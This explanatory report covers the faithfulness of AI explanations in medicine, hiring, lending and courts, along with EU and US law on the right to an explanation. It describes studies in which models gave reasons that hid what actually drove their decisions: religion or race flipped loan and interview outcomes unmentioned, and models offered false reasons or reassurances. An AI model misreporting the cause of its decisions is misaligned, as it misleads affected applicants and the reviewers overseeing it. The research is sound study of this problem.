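The few errors in the radiology study were GPT-4's own. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomised trial in Pakistan in which researchers inserted errors deliberately. The 44 doctors in the trial had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them and use ordinary reference sources. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with errors in three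 of the six cases.

Three doctors scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages cover all six cases, although the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, they lowered them by about 28 points.

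The trial shows that trained doctors with time to check still let planted errors through. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that there was no untrained group for comparison, so the trial doesn't show that the training was useless. There was also no group without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether the doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone, or only worse than colleagues given good advice.

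Sánchez's review covers several experiments on wrong advice from other kinds of AI. In one by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced readers got 19.8% right, the middle group 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. The 30% error rate in the last 40 suggestions is far higher than in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often wrong advice misleads radiologists in hospitals.

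An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, they found a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI.

Both problems also occur with human advice. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine.

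Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases, half with GPT-4 and half without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking explains the contrast with breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI has improved detection in randomised trials. In those tasks the software marks a spot and the doctor looks at it, whereas a proposed diagnosis for a complicated patient takes nearly as much work to check as to reach independently. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the results of both the planted-error trial and the mammogram experiment, in which readers had a rating to accept or reject and no marked spot to inspect. It also suggests that a useful explanation would be quick to check. A doctor can check "see the 6 mm lesion on the third image"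 in seconds, but not a paragraph of general reasoning about the likely disease.

### Specialists, trainees and patients

Review works best for specialists in their own field. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at subspecialists on cases from their own area, the step-by-step group did 13 points better than the group without advice. The diagnosis-only group did 7.9 points better, just short of significance. Either figure may reflect GPT-4's accuracy as much as the specialists' review. The best sign of review is that radiologists shown a single diagnosis, with or without an explanation, rejected roughly seven of GPT-4's ten wrong answers, mostly because they could read the scan. However, the very experienced readers in the mammogram experiment got fewer than half of the misleading cases right.

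Clinicians' ability to review advice may also decline without practice. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose centres introduced software that flags polyps. In colonoscopies done without the software, they found a precancerous polyp in 28.4% during the three months before its introduction and 22.4% during the three months after. A change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

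Trainees have the most to gain from an explanation and are the least able to catch a bad one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others do, and that people defer more as checking gets harder. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents judged written breast-imaging cases with AI risk estimates, and the more advanced residents had about a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). That number is very uncertain with only 20 participants, though its direction matches the mammogram results. A self-explanation is probably safer after a trainee has written down her own diagnosis, because she then has something to compare it with. None of these experiments tested that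 order for language models. One study of general practitioners, cited by Spitzer and colleagues, found that early suggestions improved accuracy more than late ones, but it did not test the effect of wrong suggestions.

Patients are the least able to review medical advice, and they are the people most likely to consult a chatbot alone. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, the three models answered 30 questions posted on a public medical forum, and five doctors and ten lay people rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one.

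| Rating (1 to 5) | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Doctors: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Doctors: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: easy to understand | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The lay raters found Gemini's answers easiest to understand, but the doctors rated them least complete. The lay raters trusted ChatGPT (3.98) and Claude (3.91) almost equally, although the doctors saw a clear difference in their accuracy. The lay sample was small, with ten people whose average age was about 25, and agreement within each group was only moderate. None of the doctors' five scales measures faithfulness, though the paper presents their ratings as an assessment of it.

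Patients can still check the facts about themselves on which a chatbot bases its advice. If it advises a user against a painkiller because she takes blood thinners, she knows better than a doctor whether she takes them, but she cannot judge whether the two drugs interact or notice that the answer omits a warning sign she has never heard of. An explanation for patients would therefore be most useful if it listed these facts in plain words and referred patients to a pharmacist or doctor for the rest.

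## Reasons and causes in courts, hiring and lending

If an explanation mentions blood thinners, a patient can at least check whether she takes them. Someone who loses a court case or is refused a job or a loan may find no errors in the decision letter, because the reasons it gives can be true, relevant and strong enough to support the decision even when something else caused it.

Such a letter gives a justification, a reason that would support the decision. An explanation of the cause states what actually moved the decision maker. The invented bank's letter about repayments of €800 a month justified the refusal but misstated its cause, which was the applicant's postcode. Faithfulness concerns only the cause, so somebody could accept the evidence that models' explanations are often unfaithful and still reply that courts, employers and lenders need only sound reasons.

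### Is a good justification enough?

This reply draws on how the law treats judges. A judge publishes her reasons, the losing side can appeal, and the appeal court asks whether the law and the evidence support the result. Nobody asks her for a record of her mental processes. According to Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, people expect that writing reasons and having to answer for them will make a judge deliberate more and keep closer to the law. None of this obviously requires her to report her motives accurately, and people do that badly anyway. On this view, it is a double standard to reject a model's sound and contestable reasons because something else decided its answer.

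The argument works for some decisions. A reviewer who knows the bank's rule can confirm the €800 refusal without knowing anything about the model. But judges, recruiters and lenders often have discretion, and the same file may support either a refusal or an approval. The comparison with courts is also weaker than it sounds, since Katz and Zamir note that many judicial decisions are given without detailed reasons, or without any.

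### Judges are unreliable about their motives too

The best evidence that people's stated reasons can hide the cause of a decision comes from sitting judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), 32 US federal judges spent 55 minutes each on a real appeal from an international tribunal. The researchers varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges affirmed the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

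As a group, then, the judges did what models do in the hint test. This supports the premise that human accounts of motive are unreliable, but it is a poor reason to trust a model's account. Checking the judges' opinions for errors of law would not have revealed the effect, which the researchers found only by changing the defendant. They also could not tell which judges the defendant had swayed, because each judge saw only one version and could not forget the case and decide it afresh. A model can decide each version with no memory of the other, as often as the tester likes. Courts have to tolerate some uncertainty about a judge's motives because they have no such test, but that doesn't justify tolerating the same uncertainty about a model.

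A model's stated reasons may sometimes be more accurate than a judge's. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave GPT-4o the same appeal that 31 federal judges and 91 elite American law students had decided in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024). GPT-4o followed the precedent and was not influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was, much as the students had done. If it had cited the precedent as its reason, it would have explained its decision more accurately than the judges explained theirs.

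That result comes from one model and one appeal, and other tests have found the opposite. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), language models played jurors with varied backgrounds in controversial criminal cases. The simulated jurors held to their early impressions, and ideology or affinity with the defendant influenced their verdicts. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) estimates how facts in Chinese criminal cases shift the sentences that models predict. With Qwen2.5 72B, the predicted sentence was about 1.8 months shorter if the defender was non-binary rather than male.

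### Discrimination law asks what moved the decision

American lending law prohibits disparate treatment, which *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes as treating applicants with identical credit-risk factors differently because they belong to a protected class, such as a race, religion or sex. Whether a lender did this depends on what caused its decision. Suppose two applicants have the same income and debts, and the bank approves one but sends the other a letter refusing her because her "debts are too high." Her debts may be a legitimate reason for refusal, so the letter would look wrong only to someone who had seen the other applicant's file. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes the same point about the notices that American lenders must send. If a notice did not have to be faithful, a creditor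 could give an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

The true cause of a decision can matter even when it isn't a protected characteristic. Postcodes are a strong proxy for race in the United States, but lenders can and do use proxies that help predict repayment, so a lender may be able to defend using postcodes. It might have to show why it didn't use a less discriminatory model, such as one based on credit scores. An applicant who was told "income too low" cannot challenge the use of her postcode, because she doesn't know it played a part.

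The argument that justification is enough therefore fails for this area of law. It could still hold if models reliably mentioned protected characteristics whenever these affected a decision, and researchers have tested whether they do.

### Changing one fact in the file

The tests use the bank employee's method, except that researchers change a name, a pronoun or a sentence that should not matter. The pair of car dilemmas was a small test of this kind, and GPT-5.2 reversed its choice when the victims' genders were swapped.

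Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen real résumés from people in information technology and decide whether to offer an interview. Names signalled whether the candidate was Black or white, male or female. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In simple prompts, these instructions almost eliminated the gaps in interview rates. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew from 2% to 11% in favour of Black candidates. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12% and always favoured Black over white candidates and women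 over men.

Where the models' decisions showed a significant demographic gap, Karvonen and Marks searched the justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o read them. Neither check found any mention of race or gender. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which writes a reasoning trace. In one scenario it offered interviews to Black and female candidates 10% to 11% more often. For 63 résumés, its decision flipped when the demographic signal changed, and it never acknowledged the signal in its reasoning. Some of these flips may be due to chance, in which case it had nothing to acknowledge, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

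The instructions against bias may be part of why the models' reasons didn't mention it. A model that has just read that discrimination is illegal is unlikely to write that it preferred a candidate because of her race. If so, an employer's instruction against discrimination could remove the evidence of it from the model's reasons while only partly changing the decisions. The study didn't test this, because it never used the realistic prompts without such an instruction.

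Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, extended this kind of test to loans and university admissions, and used a program to suggest which facts to change. They call a factor an unverbalized bias if it shifts decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flips. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, fair or unfair. The table shows some of the largest shifts they found.

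| Decision | What the changed version signalled | Model | Change in acceptance, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interview | Female rather than male | Gemma 3 27B | +5.0 |
| Interview | Ability to speak Spanish | QwQ-32B | +4.0 |
| Loan | Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.0 |
| Loan | Minority rather than majority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.7 |
| Loan | Proficiency in English | Gemma 3 27B | +4.8 |
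| Loan | Formal rather than informal tone | Gemma 3 27B | +4.4 |
| Admission | Female rather than male | QwQ-32B | +6.0 |

The job description for the Spanish speakers did not require any languages. The effect of tone could matter a good deal to people who write English as a second language. A loan officer who checked refusals for signs of racism or sexism would miss it.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In the rejection, it treated his debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. In the approval, it found that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither answer mentioned religion, and each would pass as sensible underwriting on its own. Across all the pairs in which changing the religion changed the decision, Claude cited religion 12.4% of the time.

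These effects are small, mostly between 2 and 6 points, and the strict statistical thresholds probably missed some others. Many other factors that affected decisions, such as where a candidate lived, did appear in the models' reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast commented on a race-related signal in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and had far fewer unverbalized biases than the other models.

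But Grok's better score doesn't show that its reasons are more faithful, because Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as verbalized even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it. In loan cases, Grok often wrote that an applicant's background was irrelevant to the decision. If the background shifted the decision anyway, that statement is worse than not mentioning the background, because a reviewer would take it as reassurance. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the biases may still exist where Grok mentions the factors.

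The direction of the effects depends on the setting. Models favoured women and minorities in both of these American studies. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) ran 18 models on anonymised résumés written for the Singapore job market, and found that those suggesting a Chinese or Caucasian man did better than those suggesting a Malay or Indian woman. Even without names, the models could infer ethnicity from the languages a candidate spoke and gender from hobbies. An employer in Singapore that relied only on the American results would look for bias in the wrong direction.

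Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, caught some false reasons without running a second version. They used models to write pairs of résumés with the same qualifications but different demographic signals, and allowed the screening model to choose neither. Because the candidates are equally qualified by design, a model that calls one better qualified must be wrong. The researchers read the justifications by hand and found some in which the model acknowledged that the candidates were equal but still chose one for a false reason, such as "better formatting" when the formats were alike. They give no count, so this may be rare. GPT-5 did well in the same tests, usually declining to choose and selecting the demographic groups at nearly equal rates when forced to choose.

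### Does writing reasons restrain a model?

Stated reasons may also be worth having because, as Katz and Zamir's account of why judges write reasons suggests, having to justify a decision may improve it, even if the text does not fully record what caused the decision. The closest equivalent for a model is to write its reasoning before it answers.

Evidence is mixed on whether asking a model to reason before it decides reduces bias. When Karvonen and Marks added a description of Meta's culture and asked three commercial models for a bare yes or no, the racial gap in hiring was 6% to 9%. The gap disappeared when they asked for step-by-step reasoning first, but returned when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Arcuschin and colleagues, whose models all reasoned before deciding, found smaller gaps on the same résumés than Karvonen and Marks had reported, which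 is consistent with reasoning reducing bias. But in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and seemed to increase it in some models. On the loan task, Arcuschin and colleagues found as many unverbalized biases in QwQ-32B, which was specially trained to reason, as in a similar model without that training.

### A good reason for either outcome

An appeal court can catch a judge whose reasons do not support her decision, but this protects people only if bad decisions are hard to justify. The two answers about the debt-to-income ratio suggest that a model can do this easily. Veldanda's *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) provides broader evidence, although he collected it for another purpose. He gave five models scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgment, and asked them to explain a stated decision and then the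 opposite one. Across 400 pairs of prompts, the only explanations missing were four lost to technical errors. Nobody rated how convincing the explanations were, but Kim and colleagues had found that people rate a chatbot's justifications of wrong answers as highly as those of right ones.

Lawyers can also argue either side of a case, but a court hears both sides before it decides, whereas an applicant rejected by the bank gets only the argument for rejecting her.

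The argument for justification can be repaired by treating a reason as a commitment. If the bank refuses one applicant because her repayments would take 25% of her income, it should refuse everybody at 25% whose file is otherwise the same. Judges are under some pressure to keep such commitments, because lawyers quote their earlier judgments back to them. A model's next decision isn't bound by the reason in its last letter, so someone else has to compare the files. A reviewer who did this would soon notice that "debts too high" applied to some people and not others with the same debts, and would start to look for the difference. The repaired argument therefore leads her to investigate the cause, which the original argument treated as unnecessary.

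### The same factor, thousands of times

Judges in a court system have different prejudices, some of which may offset each other, but a lender that uses one model applies the same hidden preference to every application. If the model responded to religion as Claude Sonnet 4 did, it would approve about 370 more of 10,000 loan applicants if they all belonged to minority religions than if they all belonged to the majority one. If a refused applicant appealed, the reviewer would find a sensible reason for the refusal, based on debt or income.

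Consistency is often an argument for using models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence, and their sentences varied much less than those of 123 retired judges. Two defendants with the same facts would therefore be more likely to get the same sentence from the models. But low variation shows only that sentences are similar across repeated runs and across models, and a preference that all the models share would not show up as variation. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen dispute the related claim that models would make legal interpretation more objective.

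A factor that a model uses repeatedly can also be absurd. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) tested models on loan data from several countries and found that the loan's ID number influenced most decisions on the American files. No human underwriter would use that number, and nobody reading a refusal letter would think to ask about it. Repetition does make a hidden factor easier to measure than one judge's dislike of one defendant, which may never come to light. Anybody who can submit a few thousand files can detect a shift of 3.7 points.

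### When a model writes reasons for somebody else

A judge or an official could also decide a case herself and have a model draft the reasons. Little documentary evidence shows how often this happens in real judgments and administrative decisions, and most of what researchers know comes from experiments. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes about public contracts. The system it describes labels each complaint as upheld, dismissed or partially upheld, and writes a short justification in the style of the board's judgments. Models tended to cite irrelevant or nonexistent legal provisions. To reduce this, the researchers limited the justification to provisions and facts that an earlier step had extracted.

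That is a sensible safeguard, and a reader can check its result on paper. It improves the justification but gives no information about what caused the decision. When the decision maker is a person, the model has no access to the cause and can only infer what a judge might have thought. The judge who signs the text is still accountable for it, so the part of the argument about accountability still holds. The part about deliberation is weaker, because a judge who writes her own reasons may discover halfway through that they don't hold up, and she is less likely to discover this if she starts from a fluent draft that supports what she has already decided.

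### Equal decisions, unequal explanations

Even when decisions are fair, some people may get better explanations than others. Veldanda's study measures this by stating the same decision in the prompt and comparing the explanations, whereas the hiring experiments mostly measure unequal decisions. He wrote 80 scenarios, 20 for each of the four areas, and made two versions of each that differed only in a detail such as a name suggesting a particular race, gender or religion. For each of the 400 pairs of explanations, he compared length, number of distinct reasons, emotional tone, hedging, reading level and other features of the text.

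Veldanda reports highly significant disparities on all eight of his measures, with p-values below 10⁻⁶². These results mean much less than they seem to, because he tested whether the absolute difference between the two texts in each pair was typically above zero. An absolute difference cannot be negative, and two explanations are hardly ever exactly the same length. A model that wrote 100 words about one white man and 110 about another would show the same kind of "disparity". He describes no comparison between two names from the same group, which would show how much of the difference comes from demographics.

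His signed differences are more informative, because ups and downs that have nothing to do with the group tend to cancel out.

| Comparison | Pairs | Difference in words | Difference in number of reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women compared with men | 105 | +17.3 (significant) | +1.25 (significant) |
| Racial minorities compared with white people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 |
| Older compared with younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 |
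| Muslims compared with Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55 (significant) |
| People in two minority groups at once | 35 | +3.5 | +0.23 |

Women got longer explanations than men, and Muslims got fewer reasons than Christians. None of the differences by race was significant. Veldanda tested five features for each of five comparisons, and 4 of the 25 results were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce one or two. The result for religion comes from only eight scenarios. So the study gives some reason to suspect that explanations differ by gender, weaker reason to suspect that they differ by religion, and no good evidence that they differ by race.

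One model, Qwen3 32B, sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. This may be because Veldanda limited each response to 512 tokens and deleted any reasoning the model wrote first. A model that used most of those tokens for reasoning would have had few left for the explanation.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, could also check whether the explanations were accurate. They trained a conventional statistical classifier to make the decisions without access to protected characteristics, such as sex or race, and used SHAP to calculate how much each fact about a person had contributed. Five language models then turned the three most important facts into a letter of up to 250 words explaining the decision. The cases were 100 people with unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets: German credit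 applications from the 1970s, employees in Saudi Arabia, Portuguese school students and American law school applicants. The models wrote the letters with protected characteristics visible, hidden or swapped.

The models did not always state correctly whether a fact had counted for or against the person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got this right 98.6% of the time and GPT-4.1 94.4%, but GPT-4o mini only 71.2%. Most errors presented a fact that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these "plausible falsehoods". Between one and five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour, but in 37 of 39 letters GPT-4o mini wrote that it counted against her, on the assumption that longer experience signals commitment. The models also invented weaknesses. In a third of the student cases, all three main facts pointed towards passing, and two of the models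 described good records as risks. One student who had failed no classes was told that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". Such cases may be more common in the study than in real life, because the researchers set a low threshold for unfavourable decisions to get enough of them.

These errors affected some groups more than others, although the models were not responding to group membership itself. Among the Saudi employees, 53% of the women and 26% of the men had between one and five years of experience. GPT-4o mini therefore stated the effect of the most important fact correctly for 37% of women and 70% of men. It made the same error about young employees, and labelling them as older did not change this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no such gaps because they made too few errors.

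In letters to rejected law school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often added that race and gender had played no part in the decision. This was true, since the classifier was not given either. But 38% of non-white applicants got such a statement, compared with 12% of white applicants, and the non-white share fell to 10% when the researchers relabelled those applicants as white. The statement also took up part of each letter's 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the less important facts in their files when the model was given their race, and 28.0% when it was not.

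Hiding race and gender removes most of this second problem, but it does not reduce the errors and can even increase them. When the researchers hid the Saudi employees' sex, age and health, GPT-4o mini reported the women's details correctly 84.2% of the time, compared with 95.6% when that information was included. It told employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their present role.

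## What the law asks of an explanation

In some of its letters, GPT-4o mini wrote that a fact in the employee's favour had counted against them. Whether an organisation breaks the law by sending such a letter depends on which rules cover the decision. For a refused loan, the main ones are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU AI Act and, in the United States, Regulation B, which implements the federal law on equal access to credit. All three place duties on organisations, and none mentions a model's account of its own reasoning. A bank may use such a self-explanation if the letter it sends meets the bank's duty.

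The rules differ in who owes an explanation to whom, and in whether the explanation must give the factors that actually produced the decision or only an intelligible account.

| Rule | Who owes the information | To whom | For which decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data | The person the data are about | At least those made solely by automated means, with legal or similarly serious effects |
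| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider, the company that supplies the AI system | The deployer | None in particular, since the information is about the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The person affected | Those that a deployer makes on the basis of output from certain high-risk systems |
| Regulation B | The creditor | The applicant | Refusals of credit and other adverse actions, whether a person or a machine decides |

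### A refused phone contract

An Austrian woman, called CK in the case, wanted a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret. The court ruled against it in 2019. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the court found that this didn't enable her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had already told her enough. CK challenged that decision, and the Vienna court hearing her challenge referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU),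 which answered them in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The information the agency gave CK also seemed untrue. The score it gave her showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court asked whether she was entitled to enough information to check the explanation. If she wasn't, it reasoned, any company could give a false one and the right would be worthless.

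Two articles of the GDPR were at issue. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only the non-binding introductory recitals mention an explanation of the decision itself.

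The CJEU nevertheless held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced, mainly because they cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The organisation must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

The wording differs between language versions. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words for procedure and principles, respectively. For "meaningful", the Dutch version uses a word that means useful and the Romanian one that means relevant, while the German and English words can mean either easy to understand or of some value. The CJEU decided that these meanings complement each other, so an explanation has to be intelligible and tell the person something useful.

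The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful, but not to every step of the computation. The CJEU ruled out sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also held that a system's complexity does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used and, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), "how they have been used". A bank that runs a language model therefore can't meet the requirement by publishing the model's parameters, or excuse itself by saying that nobody understands them.

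The judgment also suggests that an explanation could take the form of a counterfactual. In a case like CK's, the national court "could" find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A bank can produce such a counterfactual with only black-box access to the model. The CJEU did not make counterfactuals compulsory or specify which changes an organisation must report. A lender could therefore do what Martens and colleagues describe, giving a true counterfactual about income while withholding the one about sex. This would satisfy the judgment's sentence about varied data if a court read it alone, but probably not the requirement to explain the principles actually applied.

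An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive the data used, the formula, the value the agency gave her on each factor and the intervals within which different data got the same value. He also wanted the agency to disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could see whether it had treated her consistently. The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that the agency must explain any difference between the result it told her and the result of the real assessment, so a false account is not enough. But it did not hold that she must receive the means to detect a false account herself.

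A data protection authority or a court may be able to check an explanation when the person who received it cannot. If an organisation believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's law excluded access as a rule where it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR. In practice, an applicant who suspects that her explanation is false has to complain and rely on an official to investigate.

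Suppose the invented bank's model refused the €500 loan with nobody reviewing the file. The bank is the controller, and it owes the applicant an explanation if she asks for one. "Income too low" would be inadequate, because changing her income made no difference to the refusal. A list of everything in her file would be accurate, since the model read all of it, but it wouldn't show her that the postcode determined the outcome. The judgment seems to call for the explanation "We would have approved the loan if you had lived in another postcode."

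If the model had instead reacted to a sentence about the applicant's religion, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in the loan tests, an unfaithful letter would also hide a possible breach of Article 22. The article prohibits basing such decisions on sensitive categories of data, which include religion, unless particular conditions such as explicit consent apply.

The bank might try to escape these duties by having a loan officer sign every decision, since Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by automated means. That probably wouldn't work if she signs without reviewing the file. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. If the officer does weigh the file, Article 22 no longer applies, and the applicant has to rely on the AI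 Act.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act has two provisions on explanation that are easy to confuse. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to supply them with instructions for use. This helps the applicant only if the bank learns from the provider how the system behaves and passes this information on to her.

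Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These explanations cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 86* page gives this text as amended in July 2026.

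Article 86 applies even when a person makes the final decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. But it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. The applicant's claim to an explanation therefore rests mainly on the GDPR if the bank's model decides alone, and on Article 86 if a loan officer decides after reading the model's recommendation.

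Article 86 is less clear than the GDPR about whether an explanation must give the factors actually used. "Main elements of the decision" could mean whatever grounds the bank's letter gives, and the word "actually" does not appear. There is reason to expect a stricter reading, though, because something that had no effect on a decision is hardly one of its main elements. Article 86 is also in the Act's section on remedies, which suggests that it is meant to enable people to contest decisions, the purpose that led the CJEU to its reading of the GDPR. The system's role, at least, is a question of fact. A bank that writes "our staff carefully assessed your application" when the officer accepted the model's refusal without opening the file has misstated that role, even if every figure in the letter is correct.

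Article 86 covers only systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. The law firm Cobalt gives recruitment, creditworthiness assessment, education, law enforcement and border control as examples of the listed uses, so the résumé screeners in the hiring experiments and the bank's model would qualify. Most medical devices would not, because they are classed as high-risk under Annex I, which covers regulated products and falls outside Article 86. Annex III does include some medical uses, such as triage of emergency patients, but a patient whose radiologist follows wrong advice from diagnostic software generally has no right to an explanation under this article.

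When Article 86 starts to apply is harder to establish. The Act's original timetable, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, set a general starting date of 2 August 2026, and none of its exceptions mentioned Article 86. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus", then postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because, according to its preamble, technical standards were late and national governance and assessment bodies were not ready. The law firms Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and SRD Rechtsanwälte (*Digital Omnibus AI*) say the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

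Article 13 is in one of these sections, so it does not apply yet. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026.

But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, Section 1, which the amendments postponed. Until those rules apply, arguably no system is legally high-risk, so the right covers none. Credit scoring is listed in Annex III, but the listing alone doesn't quite settle whether a system is high-risk, because the classification rules exempt some listed systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The Commission itself, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, described the amendments as postponing "the rules on high-risk AI systems", without singling out a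 chapter. December 2027 therefore seems the likelier date for the right to take effect, but the text is unclear enough that an applicant could reasonably ask for an explanation now.

A transitional rule may delay the right further. For most high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, the Act applies only once their design changes significantly. SRD Rechtsanwälte report that the cut-off for existing systems has moved with the new deadline. A bank that introduces its loan model in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may not have to explain decisions under Article 86 for some years.

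For the invented bank, the GDPR is therefore the relevant rule today, provided that the model decided alone. Once Article 86 applies, an officer who followed the model's recommendation on the €500 loan would have to tell the applicant that a model had recommended refusal and how far she had relied on it. She would also have to give the main elements of the decision, which did not include income.

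### The factors "actually considered or scored"

American credit law is older and more direct. Under Regulation B, a creditor must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she has a right to receive them. According to the rule's text, as quoted on the banking forum BankersOnline, it is not enough to cite the creditor's internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

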